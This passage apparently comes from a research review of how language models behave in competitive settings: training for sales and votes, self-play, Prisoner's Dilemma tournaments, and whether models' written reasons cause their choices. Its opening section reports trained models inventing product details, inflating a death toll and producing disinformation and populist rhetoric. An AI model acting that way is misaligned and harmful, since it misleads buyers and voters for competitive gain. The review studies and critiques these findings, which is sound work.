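In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the elections and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose for both models. The measured behaviour became less common in only one of their ten comparisons, which was for Llama's false social media posts.

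The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was because it pairs results from different versions of the training or from different models. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but the sales gain is from the first version of the training and the rise in deception is from the second. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

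The absolute changes are also small. If GPT-4o checked one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is unlikely to be chance. Nine of the ten comparisons showed an increase, which is better evidence than most of the individual figures, although some of the comparisons used the same messages.

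Deception can't explain most of the gain in sales. Training raised the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. People also chose the new pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. A company might therefore be able to train for better pitches and remove the false ones without losing much of the gain.

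These results show a habit rather than reasoning about a rival, because the model never saw the competing message when it wrote its own. It learned what the audience tended to like and applied that to new products. The results don't show that competition caused the dishonesty. Any further training might have made the model less accurate, and a version trained on randomly chosen pitches would have shown whether it did.

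### Learning by playing against itself

In self-play, a model learns by playing both sides of a game, so its opponent improves as it does. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The model received a reward only at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Since the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, winning from that position is a weaker sign of skill. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the results for each role in each game, and subtracted it from the reward:

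learning signal = result − average result for that role

If the first player averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

Nie and colleagues prove that a model learns nothing from another self-play setup, in which it proposes strategies for both players in one answer. Training rewards that answer for one player's win and penalises it equally for the other's loss, so the two signals cancel. Liu and colleagues avoid this by having each player make its own moves.

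Liu and colleagues tested the trained model against Gemini 2.0 Flash in the three games it had practised and in three new ones, to see what carried over from training.

| Win rate (%) | Base model | Ordinary instruction-tuned model | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5 | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| Negotiation | 15.6 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| Snake (new) | 7.8 | 25.2 | 31.6 |
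| Pig Dice (new) | 0.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| Truth and Deception (new) | 49.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 |

Self-play produced very large gains in new games over the base model, which had only learned to continue text. But the base model played tic-tac-toe worse than a player choosing moves at random, so part of what self-play taught was probably how to follow the rules and give a valid answer. The ordinary instruction-tuned model had learned this without self-play, and it averaged 57.6 percent across the six games, compared with 59.5 percent for the self-play model. The self-play model led by 2 to 9 points in new games but trailed by 13 points in negotiation.

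Some of what carried over from the games seems to be a way of working through problems. The average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight tests, mostly in mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Using GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning, Liu and colleagues found case-by-case analysis in 72 percent of the late games and 71 percent of the mathematics answers. Expected-value calculations were common in the games but appeared in only 28 percent of the mathematics answers.

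A model trained against a fixed opponent learned something closer to a narrow habit. Its win rate against that opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its progress on other tasks levelled off. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. A pricing agent trained against one rival could have the same problem when a new competitor enters the market. Liu and colleagues did not test whether self-play makes a model more aggressive or less honest in a market, where both sides can gain by competing less hard.

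### Prisoner's Dilemmas of uncertain length

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models adapt when the future matters less. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most with 24 players. Two models played alongside ten simple programs, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Each tournament had five phases, and successful players gained copies in the next phase at the expense of unsuccessful ones.

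The payoffs matched those in Ye and colleagues' game, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector. Every match had a fixed chance of ending after each round, and the prompt stated it. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. If p is the chance of ending and there is no limit on the number of rounds, the expected totals are

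always cooperate: 3 / p

always defect: 5 + (1 − p) / p

Cooperating earns more when p is below 50 percent. The table compares these totals with how often the two newer models cooperated against all their opponents.

| Chance of ending | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
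| 75% | 4 | 5.33 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When matches became very short, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and had disappeared by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret Gemini's change as strategic reasoning, and argue that uncertain match lengths and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful.

Textbooks on repeated games with a random ending explain that cooperation is harder to sustain when the game is likely to end soon. Gemini could have recalled that lesson, even though no text could list the winner of these tournaments in advance. In the shortest matches it also defected against nearly everyone, which requires no model of the rival.

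Changing the payoffs would be a better test. If a lone defector earned 3.4 points instead of 5, always defecting against the partner described above would earn 3.73 points, compared with 4 for cooperating, even if the game had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. A model that had learned only that short games favour defection would still defect, while one that calculated the payoffs might cooperate if it predicted that it would meet such partners.

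The models also had distinct styles. In a tournament that added Claude 3 Haiku, all three models nearly always cooperated after both players had cooperated. After being exploited, Claude cooperated again 62.6 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3 percent and Gemini 9.1 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros present these as persistent differences between the companies' models, but they ran each main condition only once and used small models of different ages. In Affonso's more recent games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated far more often than GPT-5 Nano, so the styles may depend more on the model than on the company.

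Survival was also a crude measure of success, because the number of copies of each strategy was rounded. A strategy with two copies had to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third copy. When matches had a 25 percent chance of ending, the population with the newer models did not change. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as a stable balance, but the rounding could have hidden real differences in performance.

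A cleaner test of reasoning about the rival keeps the game the same and changes only the opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that reasoned a set number of steps ahead. The study renamed the moves for the models, which tend to favour certain labels. People faced all three levels of the program, but each model faced only one level in a run. The design can therefore show whether a model does well against a given rival, but not whether it notices when the rival changes.

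### Whether written reasons cause the choice

Payne and Alloui-Cros asked the models to explain each move before making it, and collected nearly 32,000 explanations. Two other models classified a tenth of them. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's models both discussed the opponent in about three quarters of their explanations. The Gemini models mentioned how long the match might last in about 95 percent of explanations, and OpenAI's in about 76 percent.

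Cooperation rates also differed depending on whether the models mentioned the match length. When matches had a 25 percent chance of ending, the Gemini models cooperated 62.5 percent of the time if they mentioned it and 81.6 percent if they did not. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 81.8 and 78.4 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning helped produce the decisions.

The figures don't establish this, because something else could have affected both the explanation and the move. In a tournament where a random player kept returning, Gemini cooperated 93.4 percent of the time when it mentioned the match length and 13.6 percent when it did not. Thinking about the match length seems unlikely to have raised cooperation that much. Perhaps Gemini wrote only about its opponent when that opponent had just defected, and then defected in return.

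Models can also cite the same consideration to support opposite moves. In the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini cited the 75 percent chance of the match ending and then cooperated because "this could foster trust". Lee's Gemini firms described a pricing mistake as a stable equilibrium. A model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not that reasoning influenced its choice.

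To show that a written reason affects a decision, an experimenter has to change the reason and see whether the decision changes. Fish and colleagues came close to this when they rewrote GPT-4's pricing plans, which changed its prices slightly. In other experiments, researchers had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing, or stopped Qwen3-14B from reasoning first. Both changes affected play, so the text a model writes before choosing matters, but the results don't show which reasons in it affected the choice.

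Payne and Alloui-Cros could adapt their tournament to test whether a model's explanation affects its move. They could stop the model just before it chose, change the chance of the match ending from 75 to 10 percent in its explanation, and let it finish. If it then cooperated more often, the edited text would have affected its move. They would also need a control with an equally long but irrelevant edit, since a model might react to any odd sentence. If nothing changed, the model might have ignored its explanation or reread the correct figure in the prompt.

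Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) trained small programs called probes to identify the opponent's strategy from the internal states of three open models during repeated games. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. GPT-4's failure to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes was an example of what the paper's subtitle calls "broken links between observations, beliefs, and actions". Researchers could test the link between beliefs and actions directly by altering the internal state that represents the opponent and checking whether the model's move changes.

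People's explanations need the same kind of check. People underestimated the effect of the Wall Street Game's name, which suggests that they can misjudge what drives a decision. A player who defects may sincerely say that the payoffs made defecting sensible, without realising that the name also influenced the choice.

Barak and Costa-Gomes' guessing game offers better evidence than stated reasons alone. The same students played against both people and models, so the experiment shows that the type of opponent changed their guesses, even if they explained their guesses wrongly. It doesn't show that their beliefs about the models' reasoning caused the change, because some students also expected the models to cooperate. An experimenter could tell some students that the models reason poorly and see whether they guess higher, but could not rerun the same student's choice with only one thought changed.
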